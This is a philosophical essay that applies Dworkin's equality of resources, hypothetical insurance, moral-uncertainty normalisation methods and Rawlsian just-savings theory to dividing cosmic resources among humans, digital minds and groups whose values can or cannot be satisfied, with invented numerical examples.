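To apply the average-utility rule or a welfare version of maximin, the chooser has to measure the welfare of humans and digital minds on one scale, and she may have no sound way to do this. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a method that needs no such scale. In *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981), he argues that a society should give its members equal shares of resources, regardless of how much welfare each member gets from a share.

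Dworkin's veil hides less than Harsanyi's or Rawls's. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, people choosing insurance know their ambitions but not whether they have a handicap or whether anyone will want their skills. Dworkin wants people's shares to depend on their choices and not on their luck. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) describes a just distribution, in his terms, as "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up richer by saving more, but they may not keep everything they earn from being born with a rarer talent.

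### The auction and the envy test

Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people who have to share out a desert island. Brown (2010) explains in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* that everyone gets the same number of clamshells, which serve as money, and bids for the island's resources. Williams and Otsuka add in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* that bidding goes on until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again.

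The shares are equal only if they pass the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. The idea comes from the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, according to the *Editors' Note* to Varian's essay on Dworkin. Envy here means only this preference, not resentment. The comparison includes the work behind each bundle, so a man who would like his neighbour's harvest, but not if he also had to do her work, does not envy her.

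Suppose two humans and eight digital minds hold an auction with 100 clamshells each. The humans want nearby land and a little energy. The digital minds want energy and matter for building computers. The figures are invented:

| Resource | Supply | Price in clamshells | Each human buys | Each digital mind buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots of nearby land | 16 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Units of energy | 300 | 2 | 10 | 35 |
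| Blocks of computing matter | 80 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Every bundle costs 100 clamshells, so each bidder could have bought anyone else's bundle and chose not to. The division therefore passes the envy test. Suppose a human gets a welfare of 90 from her own bundle and would get 5 from a digital mind's, while a digital mind gets 900 from its own and would get 20 from a human's. The division still passes even though the digital mind is ten times better off, because the test only compares what each bidder would get from different bundles.

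The envy test is also very easy to pass when tastes differ this much. If someone took half of each human's land, the humans would probably still prefer what they had left to a pile of computing matter. Equal purchasing power protects humans better than the test does, but it doesn't guarantee them a home. The running case has 99 digital minds for every human. If each human spent 80 clamshells on nearby land and each digital mind spent one, perhaps to put up solar panels, humans would get only about 45% of the land. If each digital mind spent ten, humans would get about 7%.

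If there were only one all-purpose resource, which Mazor (2022) calls manna in *On environmental justice, Part II*, an auction would be unnecessary because everyone would buy the same amount. The running case has only one kind of resource, so Dworkin's auction gives humans 1% of it, the same as an equal division per head.

Dworkin keeps people's talents out of the auction. In his example, Adrian could be a very productive farmer but would rather write mediocre poetry. If others could bid for his labour, he would have to spend most of his clamshells to buy back his own time. Dworkin calls this "the slavery of the talented". A digital mind would face a more literal version of this slavery if others could bid for the computer it runs on, so the auction should presumably exclude that computer as it excludes human bodies. But then a mind that already runs on an enormous computer starts with a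 large advantage. Miriam Cohen Christofidis's *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) makes a similar complaint about humans, that leaving talents out of the auction creates an inequality egalitarians cannot justify.

### Insurance against bad luck

Dworkin deals with unequal talents and disabilities by distinguishing two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when a person could have declined it. Brute luck is everything else, such as being born blind. He accepts inequalities that come from option luck, provided that people started with equal shares, and uses insurance to turn brute luck into something more like it. Since nobody can insure against a condition she was born with, the insurance has to be hypothetical:

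1. Everyone has the same wealth and knows how common each misfortune is, but not who will suffer it.
2. Each person decides how much cover to buy, given her own values and attitude to risk.
3. The government estimates what people would buy on average, collects the premiums as taxes and pays out the cover as compensation.

In *Playing God* (Prospect, 1999), Dworkin applies the method to genetic medicine. He thinks a health service should pay for genetic tests that make chemotherapy more effective if citizens would generally insure for them, but not for growth treatment for a rather short child if they would not insure for that.

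Dworkin expects people to prefer insurance premiums that take a rising percentage of what they actually earn. If premiums were a flat sum, someone who insured for a film star's income and turned out to have a film star's talent would have to act full-time just to pay them. Payouts depend on what a person could earn, and she has to prove that she cannot earn more. He also expects prudent people to insure for a decent standard of living rather than an average income.

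### Cover for humans and for digital minds

A review from the Independent Institute quotes Dworkin's observation that until recently few people could get rich by throwing a ball through a hoop. Other human abilities could lose their market value as easily as that one gained it. If machines did all the work, nearly every human would lack marketable abilities, which is the misfortune that Dworkin's insurance covers. Humans could not insure one another, because nobody would be paying premiums to cover everyone's claims.

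Digital minds would have to pay premiums too, which is a problem for Dworkin's thin veil because it lets choosers know their own tastes. A chooser who wants only faster processors can guess that she will be digital, and then has no reason to buy cover for humans. The veil must therefore hide any tastes that reveal whether she will be human or digital.

Behind this thicker veil, a chooser in the running case could insure against turning out to be human. Paying every human $40,000 a year would cost $400 trillion a year, or about $404 per digital mind. Many people would probably buy that cover if they could afford it. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages could fall towards the cost of running another copy. Digital minds earning that little would have nothing left for premiums, so the owners of land and hardware would have to pay the premiums instead.

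Dworkin's payout rule would work well for humans who could earn nothing, since they could easily prove it. Brown's criticism concerns people who can earn exactly the insured amount. They get no payout, so they cannot take an easier job or work fewer hours without falling below a decent standard of living, while people with more talent can do either. If AI replaced most human workers but not all, those who could still find work might be in this position and have less freedom than those who could not work at all.

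Some digital minds might, through bad luck, cost much more to run than others. Suppose most cost $400 a year, but one in a hundred needs old hardware that costs $40,000. Insurance that paid the difference would add about $396 to everyone's premium and nearly double the cost of living. If engineers could move such a mind to modern hardware for $1,000, insuring against the cost of the move would add only $10, and a prudent chooser would buy that insurance instead.

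Awkwardly, a human in the running case has almost the same profile, since humans are a 1% minority and each costs $40,000 a year. If engineers could also move human minds onto computers cheaply, the chooser might decline to insure a human body. Someone who doubts that a person would survive the move has a good reason to keep the more expensive cover, but that reason depends on a theory of personal identity, not on the insurance market.

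Short lives are harder to insure because nobody can compensate a mind after deleting it. Insurance would have to provide extra running time or a saved copy instead. Shulman and Bostrom think a mind might have an especially strong claim to more time or other compensation if it could have run for a very long time but its owner soon erases it.

Suppose one mind in ten gets one year and the rest get 50. Insurance that shared the time equally would give everyone about 45 years, so the lucky ones would each give up about five. A chooser who thinks an early death is bad in itself would probably buy it. If nine in ten get one year, equal sharing gives everyone only about six, and she may prefer to go uninsured. If every mind gets one year, insurance cannot help, because nobody has extra years to share.

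### When a designer chooses the tastes

Dworkin holds people responsible for their own tastes. Equality of welfare would give more money to someone who is miserable without champagne, whereas his auction gives her the same number of clamshells to bid with as everyone else. This is useful if companies can build minds to order. A designer could make a mind that is miserable unless it owns a star, and equality of welfare would give it one. Under the auction, the designer would gain nothing by making it so hard to please.

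But the mind did not choose its taste, and it suffers for someone else's decision. In Prospect, Dworkin calls the boundary between chance and choice "the spine of our morality" and thinks people fear genetic engineering because it would move that boundary. He points out that we feel a greater duty to compensate victims of industrial accidents than people born with genetic defects, and asks how this would change if other people's decisions had made us as we are. A digital mind's expensive taste is neither its own choice nor an accident of nature, so his theory does not clearly cover it.

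One way to classify a taste that a designer gave a mind is to ask whether the mind is glad to have it. Dworkin treats a craving that a person wishes she did not have as a kind of handicap, which she could insure against. But Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably make minds that endorse their preferences. The designer could then determine whether a mind's taste counts as a handicap or an ambition, and so whether the mind gets any compensation. It seems better to make the designer pay, as a factory owner pays for an accident, and leave the mind's own share of resources unchanged.

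Very cheap tastes cause the opposite problem. A mind that only wants somebody to press a red button once has little use for its clamshells. If its designer also made it loyal, it might give them to him, and he would then have gained an extra share by building it. Cheap tastes can also make the envy test useless. If a company built workers that prefer a bare minimum to any larger bundle, they would envy nobody, and the division would pass the test even if their owners had a million times as much.

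Welfare rules face this problem too, since contented servants score very well on welfare. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue* mentions Amartya Sen's similar point about humans, that if men are brought up to expect more from life than women, they take more resources to satisfy. Equal purchasing power at least gives each worker something to use if it later changes its mind, though its designer might have made sure that it never would.

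### Whether the insurance pays too little

Michael Otsuka objects that insurance leaves many unlucky people badly off. If no affordable policy fully makes up for going blind, people will buy partial cover, and those who go blind will still envy those who can see. A Pomona College source makes the same point about disability, since hardly anyone would pay the premiums for a policy that removed all envy. Otsuka thinks a consistent version of Dworkin's theory would require far larger transfers, to the point of "mutually shared misery" where no compensation is enough.

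Dworkin replies that equality requires people to face the same risks, not to end up equally well off. Otsuka answers by imagining a horrible mental illness whose only treatment is expensive and barely works. Someone then discovers a miracle cure that anyone can cheaply insure for. Otsuka thinks this brings society closer to equality of resources, whereas Dworkin thinks society was already equal because everyone had the same chance to insure. Williams defends Dworkin by distinguishing a just response to the facts from a state of affairs that is good in itself. If nobody could have cured the illness earlier, failing to cure it was not unjust, even if the world is better with the cure.

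This defence is much weaker for a digital mind with a short lifespan, because its owner sets the lifespan and could set a longer one. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, goes further than Otsuka and argues that people should never bear responsibility for good or bad luck, even in gambles they chose. He still finds a rationale for some policies like Dworkin's.

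The economist John Roemer raised a more damaging problem in the 1980s. Someone who maximises her expected welfare buys insurance that gives her money in the outcomes where it will do her the most good, which need not make her equally well off in all of them. If a disability made money less useful to her, she would agree to have less of it when disabled, and the insurance market would transfer money from disabled people to others.

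In the running case, suppose the chooser starts with an equal share, does not know what kind of being she will be, and can bet at fair odds. She will bet away most of what she would own as a human. Humans end up with 0.011% instead of 1%, the same share as under the average-utility rule. The auction avoided comparing humans with digital minds, but the chooser has to compare the two lives before she can make this bet.

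A defender of Dworkin can allow only insurance policies that compensate for misfortunes, so that nobody can bet away her initial share. Humans would then keep at least 1%. This restriction seems reasonable, but it needs a separate justification, because Roemer's chooser would want to remove it. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being Fall 2023* (2023) raises a related doubt about whether hypothetical insurance involves a real choice, since a blind person who receives too little never actually declined a better policy.

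### More copies and more clamshells

Equal initial shares also reward copying. Suppose one digital mind in the small auction makes ten copies of itself before the bidding, and each copy gets 100 clamshells. The original and its copies then hold 55% of the money, up from 10%. The humans keep their 16 plots because the copies do not want land. But the price of energy more than doubles, so each human can buy fewer than five units instead of ten. Making the copies share the original's 100 clamshells would prevent this, but would leave each of the 11 minds with about nine.

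### Wealth that somebody has produced

Dworkin's survivors find resources already on their island, whereas people have to build data centres and train AI models. Nozick thought that such goods already belong to whoever made them or acquired them fairly, so there is nothing for an auctioneer to share out. He also held that taxing earnings to redistribute them is comparable to forced labour. In Brown's account, Dworkin answers that a tax is just if it matches the premium people would have agreed to as equals. This would not persuade Nozick, who denies that people's holdings have to come from an equal starting point.

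If digital minds do the work and own themselves, the principle behind Nozick's objection gives the product of their labour to them rather than to AI companies. The same principle would make the $404 premium for humans a form of forced labour.

A better reply separates what people make from what they find, such as the stars, sunlight and land. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* starts from the principle that everyone has a claim to an equally valuable share of Earth's natural resources. Critics say that nobody can divide such varied things into equal shares. Mazor answers that heirs do this with estates, sometimes by bidding with equal amounts of play money.

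Mazor would also divide rights instead of physical portions. Heirs who are happy to share a holiday home can each get a right to use it and a right that the others not wreck it, instead of splitting or selling it. Similarly, humans could get the right to live on Earth and to stop anyone dismantling it, while digital minds could get rights to sunlight that now misses Earth. This would protect a human home better than bidding for plots of land.

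Mazor also allows exceptions to equal shares. He would let a poor generation mine an unremarkable canyon to relieve its disadvantage, even if equal division would forbid this, but he would not let that generation mine the Grand Canyon. A similar exception could give extra natural resources to humans who had no way to earn a living.

How much this reply achieves depends on how much of the wealth comes from nature. Suppose, for illustration, that natural resources account for a tenth of a $6 quadrillion economy. Dividing that tenth among 10 billion humans would give each $60,000 a year, but dividing it among all trillion individuals in the running case would give each only $600. The proportion is hard to establish because stars and the spacecraft that reach them are worth little without each other. Auctioning rights to a star before anyone has built there could help, because the price would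 reflect what bidders expect the star to add. Whoever develops it could keep the rest of the value.

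## Sharing between values that can be satisfied and values that cannot

Rawls's parties, unlike the people who buy insurance behind Dworkin's veil, do not know what they want from life, so they have to allow for holding almost any values once the veil lifts. A chooser in their position might turn out to want a comfortable life on Earth, or as many happy minds as the universe can support. She has to divide the universe's resources before she finds out.

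Both rules still apply. Let Vᵢ(x) be how good division x is according to value system i, and let pᵢ be the chance that she will hold that system. Maximin now looks only at the lowest Vᵢ, while the average-utility rule picks the division that maximises:

**p₁ × V₁(x) + p₂ × V₂(x) + … + pₙ × Vₙ(x)**

Philosophers use the same formula for moral uncertainty, where someone has to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. Each p is then that person's confidence in a theory, so a theory that nobody else believes can still carry a lot of weight. Behind the veil, each p depends on how many people hold the values, whether or not they are right to. Just as someone who could mass-produce minds with chosen values could win elections, they could also increase the weight of those values behind the veil.

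### Values with and without a limit

A small share of resources is enough to satisfy satiable values almost fully. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes a future it calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or elsewhere, and are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Someone with ordinary values might think this is about as good as a future could be, and it needs only one solar system.

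A total utilitarian has insatiable values, because she thinks a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so by her standards even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible.

Insatiable values can be selfish. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss for themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. Competition for status can also make it impossible to satisfy everyone, even if each person's wish is satiable. A person who only wants to be the richest alive stops wanting more once she is, but if many people have that wish, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

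Many people probably hold both kinds of values. They care about their own comfort, which takes limited resources, and about some larger cause that could absorb any amount. If so, they would be expected to spend a larger share of each extra dollar on the cause as they get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers weak evidence against this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

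A related distinction is between bounded and unbounded views of value. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good a whole world can be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function f that flattens out as the total grows:

**V = f(total well-being)**

A bounded view can't always be satisfied in practice. The limit might be so high that all the reachable galaxies together would not come close to it. Or the limit might apply to the entire universe, including distant alien civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be a tiny part of the total, so each extra unit of resources humanity used would add almost the same value. Someone with such a view would divide resources much as an unbounded utilitarian would.

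### Three cases on one scale

Suppose each division of resources has a score from 0 to 100 under every value system. For a satiable view that receives a share s of all resources, the score is 100 + 2.5 × log₁₀(s), or 0 if it receives nothing. For an insatiable view, the score is 100 times its share. These are the invented curves from the running case, applied to value systems instead of humans and digital minds.

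In the first case, the chooser is equally likely to hold the satiable or the insatiable view. The average is highest when 2.5 / (s × ln 10) = 100, which gives the satiable view about 1.1% of resources. That is about a hundred times the share humans got under the same rule in the running case, because there the chooser had only a 1% chance of being human.

In the second case, both views are insatiable and want to use the resources in incompatible ways. If the views are equally likely, one scores 100 × s and the other 100 × (1 − s), so the average is 50 however she divides the resources. If 51% of people hold the first view, the average becomes 49 + 2 × s, which is highest when the first view gets everything, though only one point higher than with an equal split.

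The third case has the same two views but uses maximin. Each gets half, whatever the weights.

| Views | Rule | First view's share | First view's score | Second view's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable and insatiable, equally likely | Average | 1.1% | 95.1 | 98.9 |
| Satiable and insatiable | Maximin | 3.6% | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Two insatiable, equally likely | Average | Any | 0 to 100 | 100 to 0 |
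| Two insatiable, 51 to 49 | Average | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Two insatiable | Maximin | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The average-utility and maximin rules nearly agree when one view is satiable, but differ completely when neither is. Both then give unattractive results. The average-utility rule could give one view the whole universe because of a small survey error, while maximin would give half of it to a view that one person in a hundred holds. Maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores is a reasonable compromise. It gives each insatiable view a share equal to its weight, which means 51% and 49% in the second case.

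### Choosing the scale

All these results depend on the scores being comparable, but units are as arbitrary for value systems as for individuals. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a theory that measures value in "micro-utils" gets a million times too much weight relative to one that uses "utils".

In the first case, making the insatiable view's scale ten times as long would cut the satiable view's share to a tenth, just as greater efficiency in digital minds cut the humans' share. Between two equally likely insatiable views, the average-utility rule would give everything to the one with the longer scale, even if the difference were slight. If one view's scores ran to 1,000 and the other's to 100, maximin would give 91% of the resources to the second.

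Range normalisation puts every view on the same scale, from its worst option to its best, as Karni and Weymark do for individuals. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that it fails to give theories an equal say. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst options are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. She could save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. The absolutist theory puts nearly every act at the top or the bottom of its scale, so range normalisation makes her lie as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony. She would have to tell the truth even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

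MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which rescales every theory's scores to be equally spread out around their average. They give two main arguments. First, a theory that scored all options the same would have no influence, so a theory's influence should depend on how far its scores are from being uniform. If that distance is the ordinary geometric one, equal influence means equal variance. Second, they compare theories to voters and argue that a tiny increase in the chooser's confidence in any theory should improve her expected decisions by the same amount, measured by that theory's rescaled scores, which happens only under variance normalisation.

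Other methods fix the distance between the average option and either the best or the worst one. The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls the first of these max-mean normalisation, and Amartya Sen suggested a version of the second. The choice makes an enormous difference in the first case. If the chooser treats every possible split as equally likely when she works out averages and spreads, the average-utility rule gives:

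| What the two views have in common | Satiable view's share |
|---|---|
| Distance from worst to average | 0.55% |
| Distance from worst to best (range) | 1.1% |
| Variance | 29% |
| Distance from average to best | 50% |

The satiable view does so well under variance normalisation because its scores hardly vary. Almost any split gives it more than 90, so the method scales up its small differences until they matter as much as the insatiable view's large ones. But this depends on which splits she considers. Variance normalisation gives the satiable view 1.1% again if she considers only the four rows of the running case and weights them equally. MacAskill and colleagues would have her weight the splits by the probabilities she would assign before learning anything about the world. That is hard to apply when people are trying to agree on a division, since they could start from different probabilities.

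### Whether the scale favours insatiable values

Range normalisation can look unfair to insatiable views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. For an unbounded view, this made the best possible future vastly better. A method that fixes the difference in value between extinction and the best possible future would then cut the unbounded view's weight in decisions about outcomes of a known size to less than a billionth of what it was. *No Easy Eutopia* points out this implication, which Forethought finds absurd.

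The same thing happens on a small scale in the first case. Suppose there turn out to be ten times as many resources as expected. If both views keep their old units, the insatiable view gets all the extra, as digital minds did when the economy in the running case grew. If the chooser resets both scales to 0 to 100, the satiable view still gets about 1.1% of the total. That is now ten times as much as before, though its holders barely want the extra.

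But keeping the old units can give insatiable views almost all resources. Suppose holders of the insatiable view value each of 20 billion galaxies as highly as other people value their whole utopia. The insatiable view's maximum score is then 2 trillion instead of 100. Even if only one person in a million holds this view, the average-utility rule leaves the satiable view about 0.00005% of resources.

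*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) mathematically defines this problem, in which a theory dominates decisions despite low confidence in it. The paper proposes ranking options by their median score, or by an average that excludes the most extreme scores. These methods would stop the one-in-a-million view from winning, but the median doesn't help in the second case. When 51% of people hold one view, the median score is always theirs, so they still get everything.

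One might object that a theory cannot be treated unfairly, so if it implies that more is at stake, the chooser should accept that. This objection is stronger for someone trying to find the true morality than for someone behind a veil, who will be a person with those values and can be treated unfairly. But fairness to people does not settle how to scale different people's values against each other. Whether someone with boundless ambitions has a larger claim than someone with modest ones is much the same question as whether a super-beneficiary does.

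### Nearby resources and distant ones

Most ordinary human values concern Earth and its surroundings, while a total utilitarian can use matter anywhere. The discussion so far has ignored this difference by treating all resources as alike. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested setting aside a preserve such as the Milky Way for human needs, even if nearly everything else went to producing as much pleasure as possible. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar arrangement, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. More elaborate versions divide space into layers, with familiar human life at the centre and stranger uses further out.

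Suppose the two groups value the resources as follows. The numbers are invented:

| Resources | Value to people with ordinary values | Value to people with expansive values |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 95 | 1 |
| Distant | 5 | 99 |

If the two groups split both kinds of resources equally, each scores 50. If one group gets everything nearby and the other gets everything distant, they score 95 and 99. This second division is the result under the average-utility rule. Under maximin, the only difference is that the first group also gets about 4% of the distant resources.

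This division also depends much less on the choice of scale. Multiplying all the expansive group's scores by any number from about 0.06 to 94 would not change what the average-utility rule picks. I think the arrangement's main attraction is that people could agree to it without first agreeing on how to compare their values.

The expansive group also gives up little this way. The Milky Way is one of 20 billion reachable galaxies, whereas the 1.1% from the first case would be about 220 million galaxies.

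The arrangement works less well if nearby resources cannot satisfy all ordinary values. Some people want distant space left untouched because it is beautiful, and two faiths may want the same holy hill on Earth. Tastes might also change with wealth. Forethought suggests that people bargaining today might be content with goods that satisfy them quickly, but once very rich, they would want as much as they could get of whatever was left. A mistake could be permanent, because a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker.

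### What trade can add

People can also reach a division like this by trading. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because other owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better.

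Groups can gain from trade whenever they value different places or materials, or differ in their patience or attitude to risk. Sometimes the same resources can also serve both groups. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each group considered that society 90% as good as its own ideal, both would get 90% of what they want, instead of the 50% they would get by dividing the resources evenly.

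Forethought expects much smaller gains between insatiable views, because the best use of resources according to one view is probably close to worthless according to another. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two groups that value the worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Forethought's rough guess is that for every person with altruistic preferences, about ten will have insatiable preferences of some kind. They would all want the distant galaxies, so dividing near resources from far ones would leave nearly all resources subject to the conflict in the second case. Forethought still recommends giving a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because this could bring many of those views close to their best possible future while taking very little from the rest.

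### Objections to what other people do with their share

The cases above assume that people care only about their own share. Some environmentalists and people focused on preventing suffering might regard any widespread settlement of space as a catastrophe, however fairly people divided it.

Suppose holders of the satiable view in the first case also lose one point for every 1% of resources that the other group uses. Their losses exactly cancel the other group's gains, so the average-utility rule gives the satiable group everything. If they lost half a point per 1% instead, their share would double from 1.1% to 2.2%. The rule therefore gives people more resources if they object to how others use theirs. Rescaling both groups' scores to run from 0 to 100 removes this advantage and returns the satiable group's share to 1.1%, but its members then score only 48 instead of 95 because they dislike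 how the other group uses the rest.

Some views are so sensitive to suffering that hardly any compromise would satisfy them. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a bounded view that adds up good and bad things separately, and on which common-sense utopia is at least half as good as the best possible future. On this view, if people settled all 10^22 reachable stars and one star system's worth of resources went to producing misery, the future would lose more than half its possible value.

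Threats are a more practical danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over some of his resources. If Bob thinks one unit of resources spent on cruelty does as much harm as ten units spent on his own projects do good, Alice can demand almost ten units by threatening to spend one. Bob ends up worse off whether or not he gives in, and the more he cares about preventing harm, the more Alice can extract.

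A chooser who might turn out to be Bob has a strong reason to ban such threats. Forethought thinks preventing them is worth considerable sacrifice, but is unsure whether every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or whether such a system would last. Forethought also says it has not studied the subject in depth.

Nobody should have to accommodate values like a sadist's wish for victims. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences his utilitarianism counts, and Rawls held that interests that require injustice have no value. The veil supports at least part of this exclusion, because a chooser behind it could turn out to be either the sadist or one of his victims. It gives her less reason to exclude the preferences of the environmentalist, who wants to stop other people's projects but wishes nobody harm.

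Any power to exclude values can also be abused. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban activities that matter little to them but a great deal to a minority. Since the chooser might belong to that minority, she would want the ban to cover cruelty and threats, but not uses of space that the majority merely finds pointless.

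## How much to save for later and how much to use now

So far the chooser has divided everything as though all the claimants lived at the same time. In practice people would use the resources over a great many generations, and whatever one generation uses up is gone for the next. Rawls conceded that saving is the one case in which the veil fails to produce a fair result, even though a chooser who does not know when she will live seems well placed to decide how much each generation should leave.

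### Why the parties would save nothing

Rawls's parties all belong to the same generation, but they don't know which one. Saving leaves them with less and benefits only later generations. They would like earlier generations to have saved, but nothing they choose now can change whether those generations did. Either way, a self-interested party has more if her own generation saves nothing. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does.

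Rawls thought that putting the members of every generation behind one veil would "stretch fantasy too far". A deeper problem is that savings policy affects when people have children and with whom, so after enough generations two different policies would produce entirely different people. An assembly of everyone who will ever live can't sensibly vote on a policy under which some of its own members never exist.

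In 1971 Rawls kept the parties in a single generation but had them represent family lines and care about their nearest descendants, which gives them a reason to save. The philosopher Jane English objected that this builds the conclusion into the premises. Brandstedt adds that most people care a great deal about their children and climate change continues anyway, so a lack of care is probably not what makes neglecting later generations unfair. Care for one's grandchildren is also a poor guide to saving resources that could last for billions of years, and a manufactured mind might have no family line.

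Rawls later adopted an answer that Jane English had published in 1977. The parties must choose the savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed, so a party who hopes to inherit something can hardly choose to save nothing.

In the seminar talk *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen asks what "want" means here. If it means what a party would most prefer, she would prefer her ancestors to have saved a very large share, and she would then have to save as much herself. And if she is glad to be alive, she should want them to have saved exactly what they did, because otherwise other people would have been born instead of her. Whatever they did would then count as just, which is absurd. Brandstedt objects that the new condition seems to serve no purpose in the theory except to solve this problem.

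### The just savings principle

Whatever the parties' motive, Rawls had a fairly clear idea of what they should agree on. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, sets out his just savings principle in two stages:

1. **Accumulation.** Each generation adds to society's capital until just institutions are secure. Poor generations save a smaller share of what they produce and richer ones a larger share, because saving hurts the rich less.
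2. **Steady state.** After that, justice requires no further net saving. Each generation only has to maintain the institutions and the wealth they depend on.

The just savings principle takes priority over the difference principle, so a society may not raise its lowest incomes by using up what later people need to keep their institutions just. Once just institutions are secure, growth can continue if people want it, but they do not owe it to anyone. On this view, if a society can already secure everybody's basic liberties with the wealth it has, justice does not require it to settle any stars.

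Rawls wanted to avoid the heavy saving that utilitarianism can demand. Mogensen cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which a utilitarian society would save at least two-thirds of its output, a burden Arrow thought unacceptable. But Rawls could not use maximin across generations either. The earliest generations are the poorest and nobody can send anything back to them, so maximin would forbid them to save, and everyone after them would stay poor too.

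Maximin also causes trouble in the second stage. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) defines saving as passing on more capital than a generation inherited, counting technology, institutions and the environment as capital. *Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) concludes that followers of Rawls should regard this as unfair in principle, just like passing on less. The worst-off people alive today could have used the surplus, and they may well be poorer than anyone who later receives it. Gaspart and Gosseries allow exceptions and accept that growth is sometimes compatible with maximin. A plausible case would be research that helps today's poor and leaves better medicine behind.

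Beard and Kaczmarek raise a related worry about who should help the poor of the future in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. They argue that even today's billionaires may be worse off than many people in a richer age, who could help the poor of their own time with far less sacrifice. That is a reasonable view of who ought to pay, but it does nothing for the future poor if their rich contemporaries refuse to help.

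Picchio, by contrast, thinks the parties would choose endless growth. He argues that they would use maximax, the rule that picks the option with the best possible outcome, because they have no probabilities to work with, a lot to gain and nothing terrible to lose. In his example, Rawls's principle gives successive generations 1, 3, 5 and then 5 for ever, while permanent saving gives 1, 3, 4 and then more than 5. But the best possible outcome would be even better if every earlier generation lived on 1 and left everything else to the last. Picchio answers that the parties cannot picture themselves as the last generation, because nobody knows how many there will be. This answer works fairly well for an ordinary society, but much less well for a finite stock of stars, which has to run out at some point.

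### The first generation

Gustafsson and Mogensen think the veil has a more basic fault. Suppose the first generation can either save nothing and have no descendants, or save and bring into existence a second generation that lives much better than it does. The parties behind the veil could reason like this:

1. Our choice of principle determines what the first generation does.
2. Later people will exist only if we choose a principle that requires saving.
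3. We exist already, whatever we choose.
4. So we must be the first generation, and we do best by saving nothing.

Rawls's later condition, that the parties must want all earlier generations to have followed the same rule, does not block this, because the first generation has no predecessors. Rawls also cannot object that the parties have seen through the veil. If they choose to save nothing, they are the only people who will ever live, so each has learned only a fact that is true of everyone.

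Gustafsson and Mogensen reject step 1. On their view, the parties treat their choice as evidence of which principle their society follows, not as a cause of anything, and they choose the principle they would be most pleased to discover they had chosen. This is evidential decision theory, and a standard puzzle called Newcomb's problem shows how it differs from causal decision theory. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box, which visibly holds $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is excellent evidence that it contains $1 million.

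Rawls's theory assumes that every generation complies with the chosen principle. If the parties choose to save, their choice is therefore good evidence that earlier generations saved for them. This gives them a selfish reason to save, even if they feel no affection for their descendants. They also can't infer that they are the first generation, because they no longer believe that later people depend on their choice.

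This single change solves several problems and makes sense of what English seems to have had in mind, though one could call it as artificial as the family lines. It also makes the construction depend on a disputed theory of rational choice. As Gustafsson and Mogensen acknowledge, a causal decision theorist behind their veil would have no preference among the principles.

### Three ways to average over generations

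The parties still need to decide how much to save, and some later generations may exist only by luck. Suppose the first generation has a welfare of 5 if it saves nothing. If it saves, it has 1, and a fair coin decides whether there is a second generation of the same size with 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare three ways of working out what saving is worth to someone who does not know which generation she is in:

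| How she spreads her chances | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Equally between the two generations, counting each as if it were sure to exist | (1 + 13) / 2 = 7 | 5 |
| Equally among the three positions she could occupy | (1 + 1 + 13) / 3 = 5 | 5 |
| By the coin first, then equally among those who exist | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 | 5 |

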